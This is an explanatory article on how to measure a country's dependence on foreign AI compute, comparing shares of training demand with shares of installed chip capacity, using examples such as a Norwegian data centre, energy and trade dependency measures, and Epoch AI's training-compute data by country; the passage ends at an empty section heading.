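# Measuring national dependence in AI compute: shares of training demand and shares of installed capacity

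## What AI compute is and how it comes to be counted by country

AI compute is the specialised chips used to develop and run artificial intelligence models, and the computing power those chips supply. Building a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and serving it to customers takes additional chips. A few companies design the chips, and one company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Governments have come to treat compute as a national resource, and they want to know how much they have and how far they rely on other countries for the rest. One way to find out is to compare a country's share of world demand for AI training with its share of the world's installed AI capacity. Both shares depend on what one counts and which country one assigns it to.

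### Chips, data centres and their uses

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and both making and using a model consist mainly of this arithmetic. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium serve the same purpose. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, one chip at full load needs roughly 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A data centre houses thousands of such chips, links them so that they can work on one problem together, supplies them with electricity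 and removes their heat.

The same chips can be used for research, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. A program runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. Before and around a training run, developers also run research experiments, such as small trial models and tests of new methods, many of which fail. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The weights stay fixed during inference, and only the new input has to pass through them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats research, training and inference as separate uses of compute, but many other sources count the experiments as training or leave them out.

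A full training run needs far more computing than a single answer from the finished model, according to *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Over a model's whole life, though, answering users, known as inference, usually takes more computing than training, because the developer trains the model a few times and users call on it constantly. Training also tends to happen on large central machines, while a small inference job can run on a phone.

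Owners can move chips from training to inference, which complicates any comparison between training demand and installed capacity. A count of installed chips measures a country's capacity for all uses, not its training capacity. Many data centres and scientific supercomputers also do non-AI work, and figures that separate AI from other work are rare. The OECD reported one large cloud company's estimate that its business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI, with slightly more going to inference than to training. That estimate predates the present boom and covers one company's customers rather than a whole country.

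### Units of work, speed and power

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. The number of FLOP measures a total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. Writers often confuse the two, although they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Even the OECD's blueprint gives the computation needed to train a model in operations per second, although a training requirement is a total.

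AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. "8-bit" refers to the precision with which the chip stores each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision.

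H100-equivalents are based on rated speeds, which real work seldom reaches, and they leave out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that world capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how many users a country with mostly new chips can serve. The OECD's expert group counted software, memory and networking as parts of AI compute, but found no single unit that could cover all of it.

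Outsiders can often estimate a site's power capacity, measured in megawatts (millions of watts), more easily than the number of chips inside. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, since servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts, one megawatt therefore runs about 500 chips. The computation those chips can perform depends on their age, because the energy efficiency of leading designs has improved by about 40% a year.

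A site at Øvrebø in southern Norway shows how the units relate. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* puts it at about 51,000 H100-equivalents, 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second and 42 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computing equipment itself. Each H100-equivalent therefore accounts for about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the H100's rated speed, and about 820 watts. At full rated speed, the site would perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in thirty days. No real job keeps every chip at its peak. If the chips sustained 40% of it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP.

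### Stocks and flows

That last step turned a stock into a flow. The chips in place at Øvrebø are a stock, because one can count them on a given day. The computation they perform in a month is a flow, and so is the number of chips a company buys in a year. Installed capacity is likewise a stock, while demand for training is a flow, measured by the computation developers use each year. Expressing each as a share of a world total removes the units and makes the two comparable on paper, but the first share still describes a point in time and the second a period.

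The dates of compute figures matter a great deal because AI compute is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year's purchases would make up 60% of everything ever bought, and the latest two years' would make up 84%. A country that had always bought a tenth of the world's new chips and then bought none for a year would see its share of the world stock fall from 10% to 4%, even if it kept every chip it had. Comparing a demand figure from one year with a capacity figure from the year before can therefore produce a gap of that size from the difference in dates alone.

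Sales records also give only an approximate stock. Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, some of which wait months for a finished building, and it does not subtract retired chips. Both practices raise the total above what is running, while leaving out smaller chip designers lowers it. Most of the database's estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two, and these are worldwide estimates for chip types, not yet divided among countries.

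### Four meanings of "national"

At least four rules are in use for assigning AI chips to countries: by where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or who made them. These rules can assign the same chips to different countries, as the Norwegian site shows. Bulk, a Nordic data-centre company, owns the campus. Bulk Infrastructure (2025) announced that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, would install a large cluster of Nvidia chips there, so the building and the chips have owners from different countries. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the possible user but marks this as speculative.

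Suppose a French developer rented the whole site. This is plausible, since Timothée Lacroix, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, says in CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* that Mistral trained its models entirely on CoreWeave's infrastructure. The Norwegian location is an assumption made for this example.

| Rule for counting | Country credited with the site | What the count describes |
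|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Norway | Whose territory and power grid the machines depend on |
| Who owns the chips | United States | Whose company decides who may rent them |
| Who uses the chips | France | Whose developers rely on them |
| Who made the chips | United States for the design, Taiwan for most of the manufacture | Who supplies the replacements |

Each row correctly describes the same 51,000 H100-equivalents, but a comparison becomes misleading when an analyst takes capacity from one row and demand from another without saying so. Counting by location adds the site to Norway's capacity, although a Norwegian company could not use it while the French tenant held the lease. France would show a large demand for training and no domestic capacity to meet it.

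The last row could be split further. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The fast memory inside them comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the most complex production machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. No country makes an advanced AI chip alone, so a count by maker reflects supply chains more than capacity.

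"Who uses them" is also ambiguous. The user may be the developer who rents the chips or the people, possibly on another continent, who put questions to the finished model. Tenants also change faster than buildings do. In April 2026 Nscale (2026), a computing company based in London, said that it would install more than 30,000 additional Nvidia chips for Microsoft at its campus in Narvik, in the north of Norway, during 2027. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that the capacity was first meant for OpenAI, which never concluded a contract. Both companies are American, so the change would not have affected a count by user's nationality. If the first prospective tenant had been French, a count of planned capacity would have moved it from France to the United States before any of the new chips were installed. A count of installed capacity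 would have excluded these chips because they were still only planned.

The OECD's blueprint leaves governments to decide whether compute still counts as domestic when a foreign company owns and operates it, or when it is in another country. It adds that capacity could be called "sovereign" if domestic law applies to it. By that test, the machines at Øvrebø would be sovereign for Norway, whoever owned or rented them.

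### How governments came to measure compute

Compute appeals to governments partly because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare it with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI, which people can copy and share at almost no cost. By contrast, large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, officials can count the chips, and supply depends on a handful of firms. These properties make compute a possible tool of policy, but also a possible source of dependence, because one state can withhold chips that another needs.

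Governments nonetheless wrote their first AI strategies without counting AI compute. The OECD's *Measuring compute capacity* observed that many of them did not know what compute their countries had or needed. It attributed this partly to the subject being technical and partly to officials' mistaken belief that AI compute was a commodity, as easy to buy as ordinary office computing. To fill the gap, the OECD set up a task force that began meeting in April 2021.

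*Computation as a National Resource*, a news item that the education company DeepLearning.AI published at the launch, describes the original plan. About thirty policy makers, researchers, hardware experts and data-centre operators, led by Nvidia vice president Keith Strier, would design a common measure and then survey each country's government agencies and national AI clouds. The survey would exclude military machines, commercial services and small devices such as phones. Excluding commercial services left a large gap, because industry, by the OECD's later account, was increasingly supplying the compute for the largest models. The 2023 blueprint also includes questions about private and foreign cloud providers.

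The news item also points to a conflict of interest. Governments like to see their standard statistics rise, and companies that sell processing power gain when governments spend money to raise this one. Strier later co-chaired the expert group that informed the blueprint, together with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and a British official. Their involvement does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with estimates of what a country "needs", which have no natural upper limit. It is less of a concern for counts of the machines a country has.

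The main finding of the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* was that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for," its national AI compute capacity. The report's web page omits the word "sufficient", but the fuller wording is fairer because partial data existed, including public rankings of supercomputers. There was no standard measure that covered the private cloud. The few companies that dominate the market treat figures on supply and demand as commercial secrets, and a cloud service used in one country may run on servers in another. Many organisations did not measure their own compute either. Of 118 respondents to the expert group's survey, 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity, while 31% said they did not and had no tools for doing so.

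The blueprint gave governments three questions rather than numbers: how much AI compute does the country have, how much does it need, and how does it compare with other countries? The OECD later took up the narrower task of counting the cloud regions where large providers offer AI chips. A comparison of two shares tries to address all three questions at once by dividing a country's share of the world's AI capacity by its share of the world's demand. The ratio is meant to show whether a country hosts as large a share of capacity as it accounts for in demand and, if it hosts less, how far it relies on machines elsewhere.

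## What the gap between a demand share and a capacity share can show

D is a country's share of world demand, meaning the AI compute that its users or developers need or use. K is its share of installed capacity, counted by where the chips are located. The capacity-to-demand ratio is K/D, so a country with a ratio of 0.5 has a capacity share half as large as its demand share. No official index appears to divide one share by the other, and published comparisons use looser proxies for demand. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, compares countries' shares of data-centre capacity with their shares of world output and population.

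### From the ratio to coverage

A government usually wants to know something more concrete than its proportion, namely whether the machines at home could do the country's own work. Write c for the capacity the country hosts and n for the capacity it needs, both in H100-equivalents, and C and N for the world totals. Then K = c/C and D = n/N, so

K/D = (c/C) ÷ (n/N) = (c/n) × (N/C)

and, rearranged,

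c/n = (K/D) × (C/N).

A country's coverage is its hosted capacity divided by its national need. This equals the ratio of its capacity share to its demand share, multiplied by the ratio of world capacity to world demand. The second ratio is the same for every country in a given year, so an analyst who knows only the two shares for each country can rank countries by coverage. To find out whether any country covers its need, the analyst also needs the two world totals.

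Training demand is measured in FLOP per year, but the formula uses numbers of chips, so the demand has to be converted. One H100-equivalent running all year at 40% of its rated speed, the figure assumed earlier for the Norwegian site at Øvrebø, performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training in a year therefore needs about 4,000 chips on average. But few developers would wait a year for a model, and finishing the work in one month would take roughly 50,000 chips. An annual average therefore understates the capacity a country's developers need access to at one time.

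### One invented country

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, and a country has 6% of demand and 3% of capacity. The country hosts 600,000 H100-equivalents, and the ratio of its capacity share to its demand share is 0.5. How much of its demand those chips cover depends on what "demand" means and on who is renting them.

| What the analyst counts | World demand | National need | Chips counted | Coverage |
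|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI use | 20 million | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 50% |
| Training only | 8 million | 480,000 | 600,000 | 125% |
| Training only, with foreigners renting two thirds of the chips | 8 million | 480,000 | 200,000 | 42% |

When demand means all AI use, world capacity equals world demand, so coverage equals the ratio, 0.5. When demand means training only, world capacity is 2.5 times world demand, so coverage is 0.5 × 2.5, or 125%. The apparent surplus comes from counting every chip as available for training. If the country did use 480,000 chips for training, it would have 120,000 left for all other AI uses, which need 720,000.

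The example keeps the demand share at 6% throughout, which favors the method. A country with many users and few developers would have a much smaller share of training than of all AI use, so its ratio would change along with its coverage.

Because foreign tenants lease some of the chips, the country's own developers have only 200,000 available and must find another 280,000 abroad. K/D is still 0.5, because K counts chips by location. In an emergency the government might try to take back the leased machines, but its ability to do so would depend on the contracts, the owner and the law.

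### Limits of the arithmetic

Multiply each country's ratio by its demand share and add up the results. Demand cancels out, leaving the sum of all capacity shares:

Σ Dᵢ × (Kᵢ/Dᵢ) = Σ Kᵢ = 1.

The average ratio, weighted by demand, is therefore always 1, provided that every country with capacity also has some demand. If one country has 80% of demand and 90% of capacity, its ratio is 1.125 and the ratio for the rest of the world is 0.5. Building more capacity cannot lift both above 1. The ratios also cannot show a global shortage. If half of all AI chips failed, evenly across the world, every ratio would stay the same, but the invented country's coverage of its total AI use would drop from 50% to 25%.

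A country's ratio can fall even if it loses no machines, as the capacity share did in the earlier example of a country that stopped buying chips. If other countries installed another 10 million H100-equivalents and demand did not change, the invented country's ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, but it would still cover half its need.

If demand means training, a country with no developers has a D of zero and its ratio is undefined. Very small demand shares are nearly as much of a problem. A country with 0.5% of world capacity and one laboratory accounting for 0.01% of training demand has a ratio of 50. A second laboratory of the same size would cut the ratio to 25, but the country would not have become twice as dependent. A country without developers may also rely on foreign models for all its AI use. Counting inference as demand would give such a country a ratio, but the question would no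 longer be about training.

The hardest problem is that records of demand show only the compute people obtained, which is often less than they wanted. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model a country's AI build-up as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, unrelieved scarcity destroys demand, while new capacity attracts more demand until compute is scarce again. Their model is qualitative and does not estimate the loop's strength, but the World Bank describes a similar trap in poorer countries. Developers there struggle to get compute from either domestic data centres or the cloud, which limits the models they can train, and the resulting weak local demand gives investors little reason to build.

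A shortage can misleadingly raise the ratio. Suppose users in the invented country want 1.2 million H100-equivalents but can get only 700,000, of which 600,000 are at home, while users elsewhere use the rest of the world's capacity. Measured by actual use, the country's demand share is 3.5%, and its ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.86 although its installed capacity has not changed. An analyst could ask people what they need instead of recording what they use, but stated needs have no natural limit, as the history of the OECD's work suggested.

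### How other fields measure reliance on imports

Energy statisticians have measured dependence for decades without using world shares at all. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, divides a country's net imports by the energy available to it. The formula in Eurostat's *Energy import dependency by products* (2026) is

energy dependence = (imports − exports) ÷ gross available energy.

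By this measure, the EU met 57% of its energy needs with net imports in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Energy in Europe* (2026). Malta's rate was 98% and Estonia's was 5%. National rates count imports from other EU members, so Luxembourg's 91% includes energy it buys from its neighbours. The EU rate counts only imports from outside the Union. Anyone calculating a European figure for compute would also have to decide whether to treat other member states as foreign suppliers.

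The compute version would be chips rented abroad minus chips rented out to foreigners, divided by chips used. If the country meets all its needs and leaves no machine idle, this equals 1 − c/n, or one minus coverage. The invented country, counting training only, rents 280,000 chips abroad and rents out 400,000. Its dependence is −25%, which makes it a net exporter but hides the fact that its developers run 58% of their training abroad. Eurostat deals with a related difficulty by publishing separate rates for solid fuels, oil and gas, because a country with surplus coal may still be short of oil. A similar argument supports separating training from inference, although a chip's owner can switch between the two more easily than an energy user can switch fuels.

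Clancy and Naugle propose a measure similar to the energy measure. It is the computing power a nation controls divided by all the computing power it can use, including what foreigners supply, so it ranges from 0 to 1. They call the measure notional and have not calculated it for any country.

Import dependency does not account for where the imports come from. The European Commission tried to account for this in *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021), a staff working document that followed the shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic. The document defines a dependency as reliance on a limited number of suppliers combined with a limited ability to replace imports with domestic production. A dependency is strategic when it affects the Union's critical interests, such as security, health, or the green and digital transformation. The Commission screened more than 5,000 traded products with three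 tests and counted a product as dependent only if it failed all three. Because the Commission applied the tests only to goods, the last column of the table adapts them to compute.

| Test | Formula for goods | Dependent if | Counterpart for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Sum of the squared import shares of non-EU supplying countries | above 0.4 | How few countries host the chips rented from outside the EU |
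| Importance | Imports from outside the EU ÷ all imports, including those between members | above 0.5 | Share of compute rented across borders that comes from outside the EU |
| Substitutability | Imports from outside the EU ÷ all exports | above 1 | Chips rented from outside the EU ÷ all chips rented out across borders |

Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight. Three equal suppliers score 0.33 and pass, while three with shares of 60, 25 and 15% score 0.445 and fail. The substitutability test uses exports as a stand-in for domestic production, because production data at this level of detail have too many gaps. The test assumes that a country that exports a good could keep it at home in a crisis. For compute, this means assuming that a host can reclaim the chips it leases to foreigners.

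The Commission found 137 dependent products in the most sensitive industries, accounting for about 6% of the value of goods imported from outside the Union. It judged 34 of them more vulnerable because buyers had little scope to switch to other suppliers or European substitutes. *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities* (Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu, 2023) updated the method and raised the count to 204. Commission economists explain in World Commerce Review that they also rank products on the three measures combined and keep the top tenth, so the length of the list depends partly on that cutoff. The updated method also covers single points of failure, which are products whose world output comes from a few countries on which many others rely. According to *DG GROW's Supply Chain Analytics Hub* (Arjona, Connell and colleagues, 2025),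 nearly 20% of the 204 products, including laptops and mobile phones, are in the highest risk class for such failures.

Rented compute would not appear on either list. The European Commission acknowledged that trade statistics for services lack the necessary detail, and customs does not record time rented on a foreign chip. The document examined cloud computing in a separate review. Even for goods, Mejean and Rousseaux argue that concentrated imports alone do not establish dependence, and that an analyst must also count possible substitutes at home and in other countries.

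Trade data can be misleading for chips because they record the trade that took place and poorly reflect trade that a government prevented. The Commission's newer External Vulnerability Index, which is built from trade data, runs from 0 to 1 and combines reliance on foreign markets with a measure of competitive position. Arjona and colleagues report 2023 scores for semiconductors of 0.22 for the EU, 0.20 for the United States and 0.18 for China. China was therefore the least vulnerable of the three on this index, although American export controls had barred Chinese companies from buying the leading AI chips since October 2022.

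### Trade as a source of power

The Commission's concentration test uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, named partly after the economist Albert Hirschman. He used an early version of it in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how states such as Nazi Germany turned commerce into political influence. Hirschman described a supply effect, in which trade gives a state goods that it could not make as cheaply, including goods it needs for war. He also described an influence effect, in which trade gives the state power over its partners because they would suffer if it stopped trading. The strength of this second effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard the trade would be to replace.

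Trade often gives one partner more influence than the other. By the late 1930s Germany bought most of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria was a minor supplier to Germany, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria much more. For compute, it matters whether the country's missing half comes from one partner, and how much that partner would lose by withholding it. K/D shows neither, because it compares the country with the whole world rather than with any one partner. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, argues in a March 2026 column on interest.co.nz that both of Hirschman's mechanisms are at work again. He sees the supply effect in governments' efforts to stockpile rare earths, make more of their own semiconductors and move trade towards friendly countries.

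Keohane and Nye's *Power and interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977) distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and severely a change abroad hurts a country before its government alters its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterwards. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise may hurt both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

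Two countries with a K/D ratio of 0.5 could differ in the same way. One might have spare electricity, money and a willing chip supplier, so that a cut in foreign cloud services would raise its costs for a year. The other might have none of these. K/D is at best a rough indicator of sensitivity. To estimate vulnerability, an analyst would have to know what each country could build or rent elsewhere, how fast, and at what price.

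Finding another host may also achieve less than it seems to. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to concentrate traffic in a few hubs. They argued that a state with legal authority over a hub can, if its own institutions allow, watch the information passing through (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their cases included SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the idea to AI and estimates that Nvidia has 88% of the GPU market.

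Hubs distort the Commission's test as well as the ratio. A country that rents equally from hosts in three countries scores 0.33 for concentration, which is below the threshold. If all three hosts run chips designed in the United States, the score by country of chip design is 1. Similarly, a country with twice its proportional share of capacity may be able to run its machines for years but have only one source of replacements.

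### The case for importing compute

Importing is common, and the European Commission says that reliance on trade is not in itself a vulnerability. Trade with many partners can make a country more resilient, since foreign suppliers can keep selling to it when a shock disrupts production at home. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable". A customer of a foreign cloud avoids the large initial cost, can rent more machines when it has more work, and leaves the provider to replace ageing hardware. A data centre built for national pride needs steady, affordable power and enough local customers, or the country will have paid for chips that sit idle.

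Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore temporarily stopped new data-centre construction to limit the load on their power grids. A low ratio can therefore reflect a government's decision to keep electricity and land for other purposes.

Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, compares a complete national system for inference to full energy sovereignty, and argues that importing AI services would almost certainly cost less and constrain the economy less. He adds that nobody can predict with much confidence how much inference capacity a country will need, because that depends on how efficient future models are and how their developers divide computing between training and inference. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about building but a weaker argument for relying on imports, since a country unsure of its needs is also unsure how much it would lose if the imports stopped.

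Najles, Esteves and Andres argue in a 2026 World Bank working paper that cloud computing is becoming a standard product. If so, ordinary trade theory should predict where it comes from. Countries with plentiful energy, capital, digital infrastructure and skilled workers would specialise in it, and others would buy from them. In another World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models 85 countries to test whether cheap electricity can turn a developing country into an exporter of compute.

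The model is Ricardian, meaning that trade arises because countries differ in their costs of producing the same thing. Each country's production cost depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre itself, and the amount it can supply is capped. Buyers compare delivered prices. Distance adds no charge for training, but it adds a latency cost for inference because users notice a delay when the machine is far away. The model also adds a "sovereignty premium" for each pair of countries, which raises the price when the buyer distrusts the host.

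Production costs differ by only 12 to 20% across countries, because hardware accounts for roughly 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and its price is the same everywhere in the model. If a unit costs 100, of which 90 is hardware, free electricity and buildings would save a country at most 10, and paying twice as much for them would raise its cost to 110. In clothing or call centres, where wages make up much of the cost, a poor country can undercut a rich one by far more.

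Small frictions can therefore determine which countries export. If a foreign host is 15% cheaper than a domestic one, a sovereignty premium of 18% is enough to make the buyer choose the domestic host. Lokshin calculates that a local operator paying ten percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler in a rich country has extra costs of about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Once the model includes distrust between developing countries and buyers in the OECD's mostly rich member states, nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports disappear.

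Actual investment roughly fits the result. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has 5 megawatts of installed data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, although they rank in the middle on cost. Lokshin concludes that the main obstacle is credibility, by which he means enforceable rules on data, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and political alignment with the buyers.

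The exact figures depend on inputs listed in Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), and some of the important ones are his own estimates. He compiled installed capacity from the figures of market-research firms and the International Energy Agency. His index of grid reliability combines governance scores with a grade he assigned to each country's grid, then adjusts for sanctions. World Bank staff checked that the code reproduces the results, but that check does not verify the inputs. The narrow range of costs is the more reliable finding, because it follows from hardware's large share of the total cost. The near disappearance of exports depends much more on the assumed size of the premium for distrust.

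If compute costs about the same everywhere, as the narrow range suggests, a country worried about a low ratio would spend little more by using domestic capacity instead of importing compute. A government whose users spend $1 billion a year on foreign compute might pay $150 million more to have the work done at home. It could weigh that against the likely harm from an interruption, or from having sensitive data under foreign law, a risk the World Bank raises. Only countries that can borrow cheaply and buy chips at the world price have this option. A country under export controls may be unable to buy the chips at all.

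## Demand measured by the training compute of each country's developers

The most direct way to estimate D, a country's share of demand, is to add up the computation its developers have used for training. An analyst estimates the FLOP used to train each important model, assigns the model to its developer's country, and divides each country's total by the world's. The usual source is Epoch AI's public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, lists 3,731 models. In this database, "training" covers the work that produced a particular model but excludes the experiments that came before it.

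### Estimating the size of a training run

Few developers publish the FLOP they used, so Epoch AI usually has to work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods, and the preferred one is to count operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it performs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, mostly weights, and calculating the corrections to those parameters takes about four more. This gives

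training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A second method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's rated speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reached. Meta's run took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% less. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because utilisation is often a guess, typically between 30% and 50% for large runs.

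Both methods need facts that several leading companies no longer publish. Epoch AI often infers the training compute of these companies' models from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute from another model's score. When Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates for all three Chinese models among the published examples were too high, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. Three models are too few to establish a bias, but the method will tend to overstate the compute of any developer that gets unusually good performance from each FLOP.

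Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label. A "Confident" estimate should be right within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within about 30.

The database also leaves models out. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, achieved the best results of its time, or has comparable historical importance. A model can also qualify if it cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater. This cost threshold rises as the leaders spend more, so a model that is a large project for a small country may not reach it. Epoch AI has made a particular effort to find Chinese models but warns that its coverage of them may still be worse. The database records the developer's country for 98% of all entries but training compute for only 38%.

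### The shares, and how the rules change them

Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, charts the database up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP allows a more exact calculation. Of the 33 models listed, 25 have numerical estimates, which add up to about 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP. American developers account for 90% of this total and Chinese developers for 7%. The remaining 3% comes from two models by Mistral in France and one by the Saudi oil company Aramco.

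These are shares of the training compute accumulated since GPT-4 in early 2023, not of one year's demand. Applying other rules to the same list produces different results.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, by headquarters of the developer or its parent company | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Same, with Google's two Gemini models split equally between the US and the UK | 87% | 7% | 6% |
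| Same as the top row, without Grok-3 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Same as the top row, with the eight models lacking an estimate added at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Number of models with an estimate, ignoring their size | 72% | 16% | 12% |

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, is based in London and has an American parent company. Splitting its two models between the UK and the US nearly doubles the rest of the world's share, although no extra training took place. Poleg splits models equally among the countries associated with them, so the shares still add up to 100%. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* instead credits a model to every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so it can count the same model several times. This doesn't matter in a ranking, but it would distort shares of a world total.

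xAI's Grok-3 accounts for 37% of the total FLOP in the calculation. Including this one model lowers China's share from 11% to 7%. The effect is larger in annual figures, because each year's total includes fewer models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding it would lower China's share to 5%.

Grok 4 is also an example of double counting. Epoch AI's figure for a model includes the training of any earlier model it was built on, so a simple sum counts that training twice if both models have entries. Epoch AI records an earlier "base model" for 19% of entries, and Poleg mentions no correction for them in the published method. Double counting would most inflate the totals of companies that release many successive versions of one model.

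The missing estimates probably matter more. All eight models without an estimate belong to OpenAI or Google, and a sum counts each of them as zero. The value used in the table is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, chosen only for illustration, and some of the eight probably build on models already in the list. Published data have since become scarcer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on the leading closed models after early 2025, and Epoch AI has no training compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) accepts that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but adds that nobody can fully substantiate the recent comparison because American developers do not report their figures. If Chinese companies keep publishing details while American ones stop, the measured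 American share will fall even if American companies are training more than ever.

Errors in individual estimates affect the small shares most. GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, accounts for over 40% of China's total, and its training compute was estimated from benchmark scores. If that estimate is wrong by the average factor of 2.2, China's share could be anywhere from 5% to 10%. The American share would still be close to 90%, because many large models contribute to it.

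Counting models avoids these estimates, but it gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. The web page for its report gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models, perhaps because Epoch AI keeps adding models. By either count, the United States leads China by less than two to one, compared with thirteen to one in the FLOP calculation. South Korea ranked third by number of models in 2025 but had none on the mid-2025 list of the largest.

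### What final training runs leave out

A count of final training runs leaves out the compute developers use to run experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development at three companies. OpenAI's spending figures came from press reports about its 2024 spending. Those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, came from documents the companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

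| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Leaving out experiments can change national shares only if developers spend different proportions of their research and training budgets on final runs. Suppose American final runs cost $90 million and Chinese ones $10 million, so that China accounts for 10% of spending on final runs. If American developers divide their budgets as OpenAI does and Chinese developers as MiniMax does, China's share of all research and training spending is only 4.5%. If Chinese developers instead divide theirs as Z.ai does, China's share is 8%.

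Such a difference is plausible because a company behind the leaders can learn from their results which ideas work and skip some experiments. But Denain and Wu consider their evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and without that family it drops to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation.

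### The compute that developers use

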